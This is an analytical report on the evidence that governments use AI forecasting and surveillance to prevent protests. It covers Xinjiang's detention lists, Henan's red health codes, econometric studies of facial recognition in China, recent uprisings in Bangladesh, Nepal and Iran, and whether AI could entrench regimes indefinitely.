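Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet, the "Aksu List", which names more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Xinjiang. The platform had apparently flagged them between 2016 and 2018, and officials then decided whom to detain. Relatives abroad recognised 18 of the names, and two experts on Xinjiang judged the list authentic.

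One woman was on the list because the platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry recorded four phone calls from a foreign number in March 2017, with their length in seconds. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister. Other people were on the list for studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off their phones, or being born after the 1980s. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 per cent of the detentions, but did not accuse any of these people of committing or plotting violence. About four in five of them were listed because they were related to someone else under suspicion.

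Calling this prediction overstates what the software did. An official who worked with the system told Human Rights Watch that there were arrest quotas everywhere, so officers began to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. A government that uses a cutoff, as in the decision models, detains fewer people when there are fewer apparent threats, but a quota requires the same number of arrests however few threats there are.

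The same official said the checks deteriorated because officers had too many alerts to investigate properly. When the platform lost track of a villager, officers would visit and ask a leading question, such as whether the person had just been working in the fields. If the villager agreed, they recorded that everything was fine. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high-risk, and that police had orders to follow the platform without question. The misclassifications would have led to unjustified detentions, and the orders would have made those harder to correct. The fake checks would then have added false all-clear reports to the data.

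According to Newsday, Nureli Abliz, a former government engineer from Xinjiang, has also said that the technology flagged thousands of people for detention even when they had committed no crime. There is therefore strong evidence that the state used machines to flag people and detained many of them. Detention on this scale almost certainly made protest much harder, but these sources contain no example of a protest that the platform predicted. The system may also have spread. According to a January 2020 procurement document, the same contractor had built an IJOP system in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, for nearly 43 million US dollars. It is unclear how the police there use it.

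### Identifying protesters

Many places use facial recognition, and it usually helps police after people have started to protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin during a one-man demonstration in 2019. Cameras can also alert police when a known activist is on the way to a march. Police could then stop the activist from taking part, but they would be relying on a watchlist and on knowing about the march, not on a forecast.

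In China, police traced people who had joined the 2022 "White Paper" protests against pandemic controls. According to Ryan and colleagues, the authorities visited even some protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with police, and warned them never to protest again. Facial recognition alone was probably not enough to find people in masks, but police also had phone trackers. The visits came too late to prevent those protests, but they may well have deterred some people from joining another.

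The street cameras that Iran uses to enforce its headscarf rules did not prevent the uprising of January 2026, when millions of people in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people. The uprising shows little about whether forecasting works, because the government did not install the cameras to predict unrest.

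Evidence from the Gulf is mostly about what governments could do, and the tools it covers help them watch opponents they already know. DW's *Middle East* (2026) describes the United Arab Emirates as one of the world's most advanced users of predictive policing, with "safe city" projects that combine facial recognition and analysis of behaviour. It considers the country well placed to use AI forecasts against dissent, but reports no case of this. Saudi Arabia uses facial recognition to manage crowds of pilgrims in Mecca and Medina. In Bahrain, Thompson reports, the authorities have used tools for breaking into phones to imprison people after demonstrations, and spyware has infected the devices of lawyers, activists and opposition leaders.

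Christopher Rauh, whose ConflictForecast project withholds its protest predictions, told DW that the team could easily produce them with a small change to its model. He thought current conflict forecasts were not detailed enough for authoritarian states to abuse easily, because the models work on averages. He expected the risk to grow as the models improved.

### Forecasting and surveillance in democracies

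The best-documented forecasting of protests for a government took place in a democracy. EMBERS, which US intelligence funded, issued daily warnings for several years. No protest forecasting in Bahrain or China is known to have been used as much. But EMBERS was a research project, and no police operation against a protest is known to have resulted from its warnings.

Some tools available in democracies, such as the phone location data that Karpa describes, mainly help identify people after a protest. The British and German foreign ministries work with ConflictForecast, which mainly covers armed violence abroad.

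Authoritarian police have also obtained equipment and methods from democracies. IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor to design the "Golden Shield", China's main policing system for censoring the internet and pursuing alleged terrorists, according to an Associated Press investigation reported in Fortune (2025). American companies sold Chinese police systems that search records of calls, payments, travel and even water use for people who seem suspicious. In 2012 Bahrain hired John Timoney, a former deputy commissioner of the New York police, to reform its security forces. These transfers show that authoritarian governments can get surveillance technology and policing methods without developing them at home, but they aren't evidence that anybody forecast a protest.

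### Red health codes in Henan

The strongest evidence that a government used a digital system to stop a particular protest comes from Henan province, China. In April 2022, four small banks there stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Depositors began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money.

At the time, everyone in China needed a health code on their phone to enter public places or use transport. A green code let people move freely, while a red one meant that they might be infected and had to quarantine. In June, the codes of depositors who had no known contact with the virus turned red. One woman in Qingdao was still planning her trip when hers changed. Another, in Zhengzhou, found that the codes of four family members had turned red as well.

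Communist Party investigators found that two Zhengzhou officials had ordered the change to depositors' health codes. The two passed the order to three others, including one responsible for social stability and a manager at the city's data company. All five were punished, with penalties ranging from a demerit to dismissal. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that the change affected 1,317 depositors, of whom 446 had already arrived in Henan and 871 had not.

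The red health codes prevented some depositors from reaching Zhengzhou and others from protesting outside the banking regulator, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. finews.asia's *Mainland Chinese Stage Mass Protest for Bank Deposits* cites reports that the codes thwarted a protest that hundreds of people had planned. Nobody knows how many would have turned up otherwise, but the link between the government's action and the absence of a protest is much more direct than in any other case here.

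The officials did not need a sophisticated system to do this, and no account of the scandal mentions a forecasting model. They knew who had a grievance from the banks' list of customers, although the investigators did not explain how the officials obtained it. They could guess that Zhengzhou was the destination because the regulator was there. The codes let them stop 1,317 people in different parts of the country at almost the same time, which would otherwise have taken a great many police officers.

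The success was brief. The story attracted national attention, and by the middle of June many of the codes had turned green again. On 10 July a crowd estimated at between several hundred and about 1,000 people gathered outside the Zhengzhou branch of China's central bank. Sixth Tone later reported that some depositors' codes were still turning red that month, so the same method had evidently failed to keep everyone away.

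Police forced demonstrators onto buses, and men in plain clothes beat them. The next day, the provincial regulator announced that customers with deposits of up to 50,000 yuan would start to be repaid, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China banks to repay some customers after mass protests* (2022). In about a month, the authorities had gone from prevention to suppression to a partial concession. Stopping one protest mainly delayed the next, because the depositors still had the same specific grievance.

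### How often a forecast led to action

In five of these cases, the authorities are known to have acted against people, and something other than a forecast of a protest appears to have prompted each action:

| Action | What prompted it | When it came |
|---|---|---|
| Detentions in Xinjiang | Flags on individuals, officials' decisions and arrest quotas | With no particular protest in view |
| Stopping petitioners on their way to Beijing | Tracking of people already known to police | Before or during the journey |
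| Red health codes in Henan | A list of bank customers | Before a planned protest |
| Identifying Glukhin in Moscow | Metro surveillance | During a protest |
| Visits to White Paper protesters | Tracing of people who had taken part | After the protests |

None of the five is a documented case of police acting to stop a protest after a machine forecast its time and place. The Tianjin scores come closest because they estimate what a person will do next, but the published records do not connect any score with a journey that police prevented.

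It can also be hard to separate a machine's warning from an informer's. Chinese cities employ "grid workers", who each watch over a small area and report incidents through an app. Several of the patents China Media Project describes cover systems that would feed these reports into AI models. If a grid worker reports that neighbours are planning a march and the software then issues an alert, the alert may add little to the report. Police can also anticipate some occasions for protest without a model because they fall on known dates, such as the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown.

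The lack of a documented case is only moderate evidence that none has happened. Police rarely publish their warnings, and a protest they prevent leaves few traces. Chinese state media do publicise successes in other areas, such as a camera system in Hangzhou that recognised a fugitive and led police to him within 17 minutes. But they have much less reason to publicise a protest that nearly took place, since that would reveal the grievance behind it.

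Much of the best evidence is also old. The Xinjiang records date from 2016 to 2019, and Tianjin bought its software in 2022, before police could use language models to read messages in bulk. A leaked log of recent warnings, showing when police acted and which warnings were false alarms, would be far better evidence of current practice than another patent.

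## Whether surveillance has reduced protest

No published record links a forecast to a particular protest that police then stopped. But if surveillance prevents protests, statistics should show that places with more of it have fewer protests than they would have had otherwise.

It is hard to work out how many protests a city would have had without surveillance. Suppose one city has 20 protests a year and another has 5. Police in the busier city buy facial recognition, and protests there fall to 15. The city still has three times as many as its neighbour, so a simple comparison would suggest that facial recognition causes protest. Comparing the city with its own past isn't reliable either, because police tend to buy equipment after a year with unusually many protests, and the next year often has fewer anyway.

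### Facial recognition and the weather

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used the weather to avoid this problem. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

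The contracts show that police bought the technology in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so police do not seem to have anticipated it.

Weather affects how many people protest on a given day, for reasons unrelated to police equipment. It matters little when nobody wants to protest, but if people are already protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a city joins in. The researchers used 18 weather measurements, such as rain, wind and visibility, from 260 weather stations. They combined these with one another and with whether there was unrest elsewhere that day, then used a statistical method called lasso to select the combinations that best predicted unrest.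 This gave a figure for how much the weather favoured unrest in each prefecture and quarter.

They then tested whether the same weather produced less unrest where police already had more AI:

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather) + other factors

Here AI is the amount of facial recognition that security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. The other factors include the local economy, population and government revenue. If c is negative, favourable weather increases unrest less in places with more AI.

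With all the controls included, b was 0.951 and c was −0.266. Weather one standard deviation more favourable therefore raised unrest by 0.951 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of AI, and by 0.951 − 0.266 = 0.685, or 28 per cent less, in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI.

Given the usual margin of error in c, the true reduction could be anywhere from 2 per cent to slightly more than half.

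Police AI might also be a sign of something else, such as a well-run local government that deals with complaints early. To check this, Beraja and colleagues ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should not be one. If good government were the real explanation, facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and state banks should appear to reduce unrest too. The table shows the results for prefectures with one standard deviation more of each item:

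| What the prefecture had more of | Change in the effect of favourable weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| AI bought by security agencies | −28% |
| The same AI combined with security cameras | −68% |
| AI bought by other public bodies | −5% (could be chance) |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −1% (could be chance) |

Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. The result for AI also held when the researchers controlled for how many police a prefecture had hired, and they found no sign that ambitious local leaders explained it.

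These checks make the finding fairly convincing, but they can't rule out every alternative. Cities weren't randomly assigned to buy AI, even though the weather is random. A city that buys facial recognition after a bad year may also recruit informers or press employers to keep their workers off the streets, and the AI contracts would not record this.

*AI-tocracy* is better evidence that the technology dampens surges in unrest than that it makes a place quieter on average. When the weather was average, prefectures with more police AI had almost exactly as much unrest as others (a was −0.002). Those with more AI and cameras combined had more unrest than others, and had less only when the weather clearly favoured protest. These comparisons are unreliable because the places with the most unrest bought the most equipment, which is why the study used the weather.

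The researchers did not observe how surveillance dampened protest. Police might have detained known protesters in advance, or people might have stayed home because they expected cameras to recognise them. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the recruits had desk jobs.

Within two years of winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues suggest that this can create a self-reinforcing cycle in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the purchases help firms improve it, and better AI helps the government keep control. They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

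### Cameras and the people who act on them

*AI-tocracy* measured what police bought, so it could not show where in a city the equipment made a difference. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, looked at individual streets. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 places in China, then compared the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests and with records of which cities had bought facial recognition.

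Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. There were fewer protests within 200 metres of the most heavily monitored spots, and perhaps slightly more between 200 and 400 metres away. Cameras alone may therefore move protests a short distance rather than prevent them.

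The paper's abstract gives no effect sizes. It attributes the citywide result to police using facial recognition to find organisers before a protest grows. That is plausible, but the data it describes do not cover arrests, so the same pattern could also arise because ordinary protesters fear being recognised.

The protests may also be rather old for a test of modern AI. Their number exactly matches that in CASM-China, a dataset of protests from 2010 to mid-2017, so they probably come from it. Chinese police had much less facial recognition then than they have now. Any early effect could since have grown as the software improved, or shrunk as protesters learned to avoid it.

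People usually have to act on what the technology finds, and several studies suggest that much of the effect comes from their actions. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) reports that complaints were less likely to turn into unrest in Chinese neighbourhoods with more human agents, while more cameras made no such difference. The agents visit people with grievances, promise them attention, and warn them about the consequences of taking their complaints further. Many work under a ten-point monthly penalty system, in which they lose one point for failing to keep patrol records and two to five points if a complaint turns into collective action.

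An agent who is paid this way has a reason to take complaints seriously, but also a reason to hide them. Chinese cities have begun to address this concealment by monitoring the grid workers who watch citizens. The workers carry phones that track their movements and must send live photographs to prove they are on patrol. The sociologist Han Zhang and his team collected 51,611 government contracts for surveillance of citizens and grid workers. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) reports that protests became significantly less common in cities that monitored their grid workers digitally.

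If this finding is right, it weakens one of the main objections to automated control. In Xinjiang, overworked officers recorded checks they had hardly carried out. GPS tracking would make it harder to skip a visit, though an officer who turns up can still ask a leading question and write down the convenient answer.

Surveillance's effect on the public may partly wear off. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) compared national surveys in China from around the time of two surveillance pilot projects. Surveillance made people more compliant in everyday matters, but the effect weakened as they got used to it and revised their estimates of the risk. A system that works mainly by frightening people may therefore look most effective soon after it is installed, which is when researchers are most likely to measure it.

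### More arrests and less welfare

Surveillance can change how a government treats people even if the number of protests stays the same. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu examined spending and political arrests in Chinese counties. He argued that a ruler who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly dissatisfied people has to keep the larger group content with welfare and public services, but that once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper than providing those benefits.

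Xu tested this using the Golden Shield, the national policing system. About 40 prefectures had completed its first phase, which included population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, by 2005, and the other 280 or so completed it later. He compared changes in spending between counties that had the system and counties that did not. This removes any fixed difference between the two groups, but it assumes that their spending would have followed the same trend without the system.

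Counties with the system then spent 11.6 per cent more on police, courts and prosecutors than they would have on that assumption. A different method, which allows for each county's spending the year before, put the increase at 3.6 per cent. Xu treats these two figures as upper and lower bounds. A third method, which gives more weight to counties whose earlier spending had followed a similar path, produced 6.9 per cent. The data end in 2007, so they cover only the first two years.

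Relative to other counties, annual security spending in an average county with the system rose by about 29 million yuan, while welfare spending fell by about 31 million and agricultural spending by about 10 million. Welfare spending still grew in absolute terms, but more slowly. The relative cuts exceeded the extra security spending, so a tight budget does not fully explain them.

To estimate the effect on arrests, Xu used the Golden Shield's second phase, in which 660 counties received camera systems in three waves between 2008 and 2012. An average county had 0.13 recorded political detentions a year between 2006 and 2017, or about one every eight years. The cameras added roughly 0.1 a year, nearly doubling the rate. When Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political arrests are most common, he found a similar increase with his main method, but an increase of only 0.04 with the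 method that accounts for the previous year's arrests.

By 2017 the difference between counties with and without the cameras had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but he can't tell which from his data.

Xu's evidence on public services is mixed. Counties with cameras had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than expected, but about the expected number of school pupils and welfare centres. They also produced less grain, cotton and oil crops, which he takes as a sign of reduced support for farming. But if the pilot counties were urbanising faster than the others, they would have lost farmland even without the cameras.

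Xu did not count protests, so his study does not show that the arrests prevented any. In the counties he studied, governments that learned more about their citizens seem to have arrested more of them and spent less on keeping them content. Muthiah and colleagues expected governments to use forecasts to find out what people wanted, but Xu's results give some reason to doubt that better information will lead rulers to make concessions.

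### What the protest counts leave out

*AI-tocracy* relies on news reports from the GDELT database, and these miss most Chinese protests. The government recorded 87,000 "mass incidents" in 2005, and a widely cited estimate for 2010 is 180,000. GDELT's 9,267 episodes over seven years come to about 1,300 a year, and only about a quarter of them were protests. The rest were public demands, or threats such as a call for a boycott.

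News reports also favour certain kinds of protest. In *Selection and Description Bias in Protest Reporting by Government and News Media*, Zhang, Lu and Bai compared how different Weibo accounts covered the same events. News organisations covered 6.3 per cent of the protests that ordinary users reported, and government accounts covered 0.4 per cent. The news accounts tended to avoid protests against the government, which a ruler would most want to prevent.

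This matters if surveillance and censorship increase together. A city that buys facial recognition might also put more pressure on its journalists, and recorded unrest would then fall even if actual unrest stayed the same. Beraja and colleagues found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, although censors probably treat the three differently. That makes censorship a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

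CASM-China avoids some of these problems by using posts from ordinary Weibo users. Zhang and Pan, who built it, found that censorship did not greatly reduce the number of events they could identify. It contains relatively more rural protests over land than other collections do. But people who fear being identified may stop posting about protests they attend, and the dataset can't include a protest nobody posted about.

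All of these studies are about China, which has millions of local officials, a single ruling party and extensive control over the internet. The same software might reduce protest much less in a country where officials don't visit the people it flags. Even in China, officials may not have managed to use everything the contracts show they bought. ChinaFile, an online magazine, analysed about 76,000 procurement notices and found that the resulting systems were only partly coordinated and that their effectiveness was uncertain.

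The technology in these studies also identifies and tracks people. None of the studies tests whether a government can use a forecast of a protest to prevent it. They are evidence that early action can reduce protest when police know whom to look for, but not that police can work out when to act.

Most of the protests were also small and local, over matters such as land or wages. Any of them might grow into an uprising, so preventing some would reduce that risk, but perhaps not by much. If a country has 1,000 small protests a year and one in 10,000 turns into a national uprising, it will have an uprising every ten years on average. If surveillance prevents a quarter of the small protests at random, the average gap will lengthen to about 13 years.

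The gap would be much longer if police were particularly good at stopping the protests most likely to spread. It would be shorter if they mainly stopped routine disputes, or if people who could no longer complain about a landlord became angrier with the government. Police who are good at containing single protests might also struggle when protests break out in many cities at once. Qin and colleagues found that social media in China made such waves far more likely and let protests over one issue encourage protests over others.

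### Four uprisings

In recent years several governments have faced mass protests despite having some ability to watch their citizens. Their surveillance tools differed greatly, and what their police and soldiers were prepared to do differed even more.

China had by far the most extensive surveillance of the four. On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that pandemic restrictions had trapped the victims. The next day people protested in Urumqi, in China's most closely monitored region, and protests followed in Beijing, Shanghai and other cities.

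The authorities had some warning of public anger. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in October a protester hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge attacking the surveillance state and the country's "dictator". But the authorities could not have learned from the banners that a fire six weeks later would set off protests across the country. A system that reads everyone's messages might have detected the anger on the night of the fire, giving police perhaps a day to prepare.

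The protests ended without a massacre. Police filled the main gathering places within days, and on 7 December the government met the protesters' most widely shared demand by dropping most of its pandemic restrictions. It detained or pressured some of the protesters afterwards. The crowds were small for a country of 1.4 billion people and never came close to removing the government. Surveillance failed to prevent the first surge, but it may have helped to keep the crowds small. Nothing in the record shows how large they would have been without it.

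Bangladesh's government had ample warning of unrest in 2024. Students had been marching since early July against a quota system that left only 44 per cent of public-sector jobs open to competition on merit. The government also had a national centre that could intercept phone calls and internet traffic, but it did not need this to know where the protesters were or what they wanted, because they were on university campuses and stated their demands openly.

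The government's response made the protests bigger. Siddiqui and Roy write that on 14 July Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina used a phrase meaning "children of war criminals" to refer to the students, and that members of her party's student wing attacked them the next day. Six protesters died on 16 July, including Abu Sayeed, whose killing by police was filmed. The government cut off mobile internet and later imposed a curfew with orders to shoot on sight. Teachers, lawyers, garment workers and rickshaw pullers joined the students, and their demand changed from fairer quotas to Hasina's resignation.

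On the night of 4 August, the army's commanders decided that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew, according to officers who later spoke to Reuters. Hasina resigned and fled the next day, as thousands of people marched on Dhaka. Better forecasts might have persuaded a more cautious leader to settle the quota dispute in early July. By August, when the soldiers would not shoot, forecasts could only have helped Hasina decide where to send them.

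In September 2025 Nepal's government triggered mass protests by blocking 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and WhatsApp, that had not registered with the authorities. Young people who were already angry about corruption announced a march in Kathmandu for 8 September. Police fired on crowds, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day protesters set fire to parliament and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army then took charge of security and negotiated with the protesters over an interim leader instead of trying to restore him.

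Nepal's police had nothing like China's surveillance, so Prime Minister Oli's fall is weak evidence about what such surveillance can do. It is better evidence of how little time a government may have to respond. Oli resigned little more than a day after the march began, and his government had known the date in advance.

Iran's government had street cameras, control over the internet and decades of experience in suppressing protest. On 28 December 2025 people began to protest over the collapse of the currency. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, then publicly called for demonstrations on 8 and 9 January 2026, so the government knew when to expect them. The crowds still grew enormously on those dates.

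The Iranian government could not keep people at home, so its forces shot them. Sara Hossain, who chairs the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, said that the crackdown appeared to be the deadliest since the 1979 revolution. She described security forces using assault rifles and heavy machine guns (UN Geneva, 2026). Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* says that the forces responsible included the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that foreign militias also took part. Foreign fighters have fewer ties to the protesters, so they are useful to a ruler who is unsure of his own soldiers.

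Nobody knows how many people died, because the government shut down the internet and outsiders could not check the figures. Middle East Eye (2026) reports that the official total comes from Iran's Martyrs Foundation. Iran Human Rights, based in Norway, counts killings it has documented. HRANA, a US-based news agency with a network of activists in Iran, gave figures for the first fifty days in a report covered by Ava Today (2026). *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* (2026) includes an estimate up to the middle of January.

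The highest figures come from news organisations. *2026 Iran massacres* (2026) cites a Time magazine report based on hospital records, and Prothom Alo's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* gives an estimate from Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based outside Iran.

| Source | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 | All deaths, of which it describes 2,427 as security forces or innocent bystanders |
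| Iran Human Rights | At least 3,428 | Documented killings of protesters; it warns that the true total could be about 25,000 |
| HRANA | 6,488 | Confirmed deaths of protesters up to 15 February, with 11,744 more cases under review |
| *IRN Country Bulletin* | 12,000–20,000 | Estimated deaths, mostly of protesters |
| Time | 30,304 | Deaths registered in civilian hospitals for 8 and 9 January |
| Iran International | More than 36,500 | People killed by security forces on 8 and 9 January |

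The official figure is probably too low. *Death toll from Iran's crackdown on protests rises beyond 7,000, activists say* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Gulf News, notes that Iran's government has undercounted deaths in earlier unrest and that HRANA's counts have been accurate. HRANA's figure is best read as a minimum because it includes only cases the agency has confirmed. If half of the cases under review were confirmed as protester deaths, its count would be about 12,000. The figures above 30,000 may be right, but nobody has been able to verify them.

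The Iranian government survived the protests, although even the lowest independent count of protesters' deaths is several times the number killed in Bangladesh when the revolt there became nationwide. The main difference is that in Iran enough armed men obeyed orders to keep firing. Digital tools helped the government but mattered less. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Human rights Council* (2026) summarises a UN report which found that the state had used digital infrastructure both to suppress dissent and to hide the extent of the repression. HRANA had counted 42,324 arrests by 28 January. Surveillance may have helped police find some of these people, but the count does not show how they were found.

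Shutting down the internet stops protesters from sharing videos and arranging where to meet, but it also cuts the government off from most of the posts and messages that a forecasting system would use. Bangladesh and Iran both gave up much of this information at the height of their crises, apparently because they considered it more important to disrupt the crowd than to watch it.

It is unclear how long the crackdown would have kept Iranians off the streets, because war soon followed. A new wave of US and Israeli airstrikes began on 28 February (UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, 2026). Ali Khamenei's rule as supreme leader ended that day, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. Later political events in Iran can't be attributed to the protests or their suppression.

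The outcome does not seem to have depended mainly on a forecast in any of these four countries. The governments of Bangladesh, Nepal and Iran knew about the decisive marches in advance, and the marches took place anyway. The timing of the protests probably surprised China's government, but this did it little lasting harm because it had enough loyal police and enough room to make concessions.

### Uprisings that never happened

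A list of uprisings can include only those that nobody prevented, so these cases cannot show whether surveillance works. Suppose that, without surveillance, 20 uprisings would have taken place in heavily monitored countries. If surveillance prevented 15 of them, researchers would have five to study, and if it prevented none, they would have 20. In either case, surveillance would have failed in every uprising they studied, and studying those uprisings more closely would not reveal how many others it had prevented.

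The absence of protest in a country doesn't show that surveillance prevented it either. A country with many cameras and no protests may have a frightened population, a contented one, or a government that quietly stops organisers every month. The prevention index that Andirin and colleagues built from security alerts has the same problem.

*Seeing Protest Before It Happens* (2026) argues that governments with predictive monitoring can disrupt protests before anyone records them. It also predicts that the remaining protests will become more formally organised and less publicly visible. Preliminary results from China, Nigeria and the United States fit this, but they also show that a fall in protest is hard to interpret. If people replace marches with something less visible, such as working slowly or refusing to pay a fee, a database of protests will show a decline even though the opposition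 is still active.

*AI-tocracy* partly solves this problem by using the weather to estimate how many protests would have happened without the technology. If the weather favours unrest in two similar cities but protests occur only in the one with less police AI, the difference is an estimate of how many protests the AI prevented. The method needs thousands of events for chance differences between cities to average out.

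National uprisings are far too rare to show whether surveillance has reduced them. Suppose there are 30 heavily monitored countries, and each would have an uprising every twenty years on average if surveillance had no effect. The expected total over ten years would be 15. If surveillance prevented a third of them, the expected total would be 10. But even if surveillance had no effect, there would be 10 or fewer about 12 per cent of the time by chance. Ten years of data would therefore be weak evidence, and by then the governments would be using quite different technology.

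## Whether AI could keep a regime in power indefinitely, and what limits it

The fear that AI could keep a ruling group in power indefinitely is mostly about systems more capable than any police have used so far. Such entrenchment would mean that the ordinary ways of removing a ruler no longer work.

### The case for entrenchment

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes what a government might do with much more powerful AI. Such a system could probably break into any computer in the world, then read and make sense of everyone's electronic communications. It could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. It could also "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow".

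If this worked, an uprising would lose the protection that hidden preferences give it in Kuran's theory. In the ten-person society, the police would find the person whose threshold had just dropped to 1 before they reached the square. Amodei adds that AI companions that knew people for years could change their political opinions, so fewer would want to protest. Armed drones could follow those who still did. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) also suggests that a state with advanced enough AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put real pressure on institutions.

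Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) reports that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 employees by 1989 and between 500,000 and two million informants, in a country of about 16 million people. If each of those people sent 100 messages a day, at 20 tokens per message (a token is a word or part of one), they would produce 32 billion tokens a day. A small language model that costs 10 US cents per million tokens could read them all for about $3,200 a day. The government would still have to get hold of the messages and act on what it learned.

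The Stasi did not save the East German government. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that better surveillance would help totalitarian governments root out dissent but was "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". He was writing about governments like those of Stalin and Mao, which tried to remake human behaviour by force. These regimes were already very secure as long as their leaders believed in them, even while they were starving millions of people to death. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

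In Caplan's account, these regimes changed because their leaders changed. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers. Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union collapsed. Deng Xiaoping abandoned much of Maoism after Mao died. The main danger to a totalitarian regime is therefore a secret sceptic who rises through the party. Caplan worried less about cameras than about brain scans or genetic tests that could expose such people, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive for centuries.

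His evidence comes from a handful of regimes, and he counted the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one case. Most dictatorships are less extreme than Stalin's, and protesters have brought down several of them since 2000.

### How rulers lose power

Forecasts and surveillance could help a ruler against some threats much more than others:

| Threat | What prediction could do for the ruler |
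|---|---|
| Mass protest | Give warning of planned marches and identify organisers, but help much less with a spontaneous first surge |
| Coup | Reveal plotters through their messages and meetings |
| Split elite | Show which officials are wavering |
| Election | Show where the ruler is unpopular, so that he can win votes, cheat or postpone the vote |
| War | Discourage a reckless attack, but do little against a stronger enemy |
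| Succession | Help to screen possible successors |

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues count 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests unseated 10 (23 per cent) and elections 19 (43 per cent). Coups caused about 9 per cent of the collapses after 2000, compared with about a third between 1946 and 2000. Many of the elections followed mass protest campaigns. If half of the elections did, protest helped end about 20 of the 44 regimes.

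Preventing protest would help dictatorships last longer, but it would not make them permanent. The typical dictatorship since 2000 has lasted nearly 25 years, which implies roughly a 4 per cent chance of falling each year. If prediction stopped every collapse caused directly by protest and changed nothing else, that chance would drop to about 3.1 per cent, and the expected lifetime would rise to 32 years. If rulers also survived every election, the expected lifetime would be about 73 years. To rule indefinitely, a government would have to remove nearly all threats to its rule at once.

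Regimes often survive the fall of their ruler. In *Autocratic Breakdown*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime. When a regime does fall, the next one is sometimes also a dictatorship, as in Iran in 1979. But in Tunisia in 2011, soldiers and officials who had supported President Ben Ali helped move the country towards democracy after protests drove him out.

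Protest removes fewer individual rulers than these totals for regimes might suggest. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* reports that revolts accounted for 12 per cent of autocrats' exits after the Cold War, up from 4 per cent before. But revolt is the kind of exit most likely to lead to democracy, according to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. Only 20 per cent of all autocrats' exits between 1950 and 2012 led to democracy. If protest stopped working, people would lose more chances of democracy than its share of exits implies.

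Protest also succeeds partly by splitting the elite. Generals and ministers have thresholds too, because deserting a ruler alone is much more dangerous than deserting him with others. When they see a huge crowd, more of them conclude that the ruler may fall, and they desert him. Each desertion makes it safer for others to join the crowd. A ruler who stops marches while they are small hides this sign of weakness from his officials. Mass arrests, however, can drive officials away. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues argue that digital tools reduce this risk by helping police choose their targets more precisely.

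Watching the elite may protect a ruler better than watching the public. If police use a system that is 99 per cent accurate to look for ten threats in a city of a million, they will flag about 10,000 people, of whom only about one in 1,000 will be a threat. If they use an equally accurate system to look for ten plotters among 1,000 senior officials and officers, they will flag about twenty people, half of them plotters. A ruler can also dismiss twenty officials much more easily than he can arrest 10,000 citizens.

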